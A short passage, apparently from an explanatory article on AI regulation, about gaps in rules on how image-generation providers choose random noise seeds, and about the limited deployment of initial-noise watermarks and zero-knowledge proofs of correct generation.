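Neither text regulates how a provider draws its noise, so a provider could meet the marking duty and still pick its favourite of ten seeds for every request. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, which could conceivably cover an extreme case of steering. Proving such a case would still require evidence of what the provider did with its noise.

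No large image service appears to document a watermark in the initial noise. Google's SynthID, one of the most widely used image watermarks, is added to the finished picture instead. Proofs of correct generation are even further from ordinary use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs as a product, and rates the technique as still needing research.
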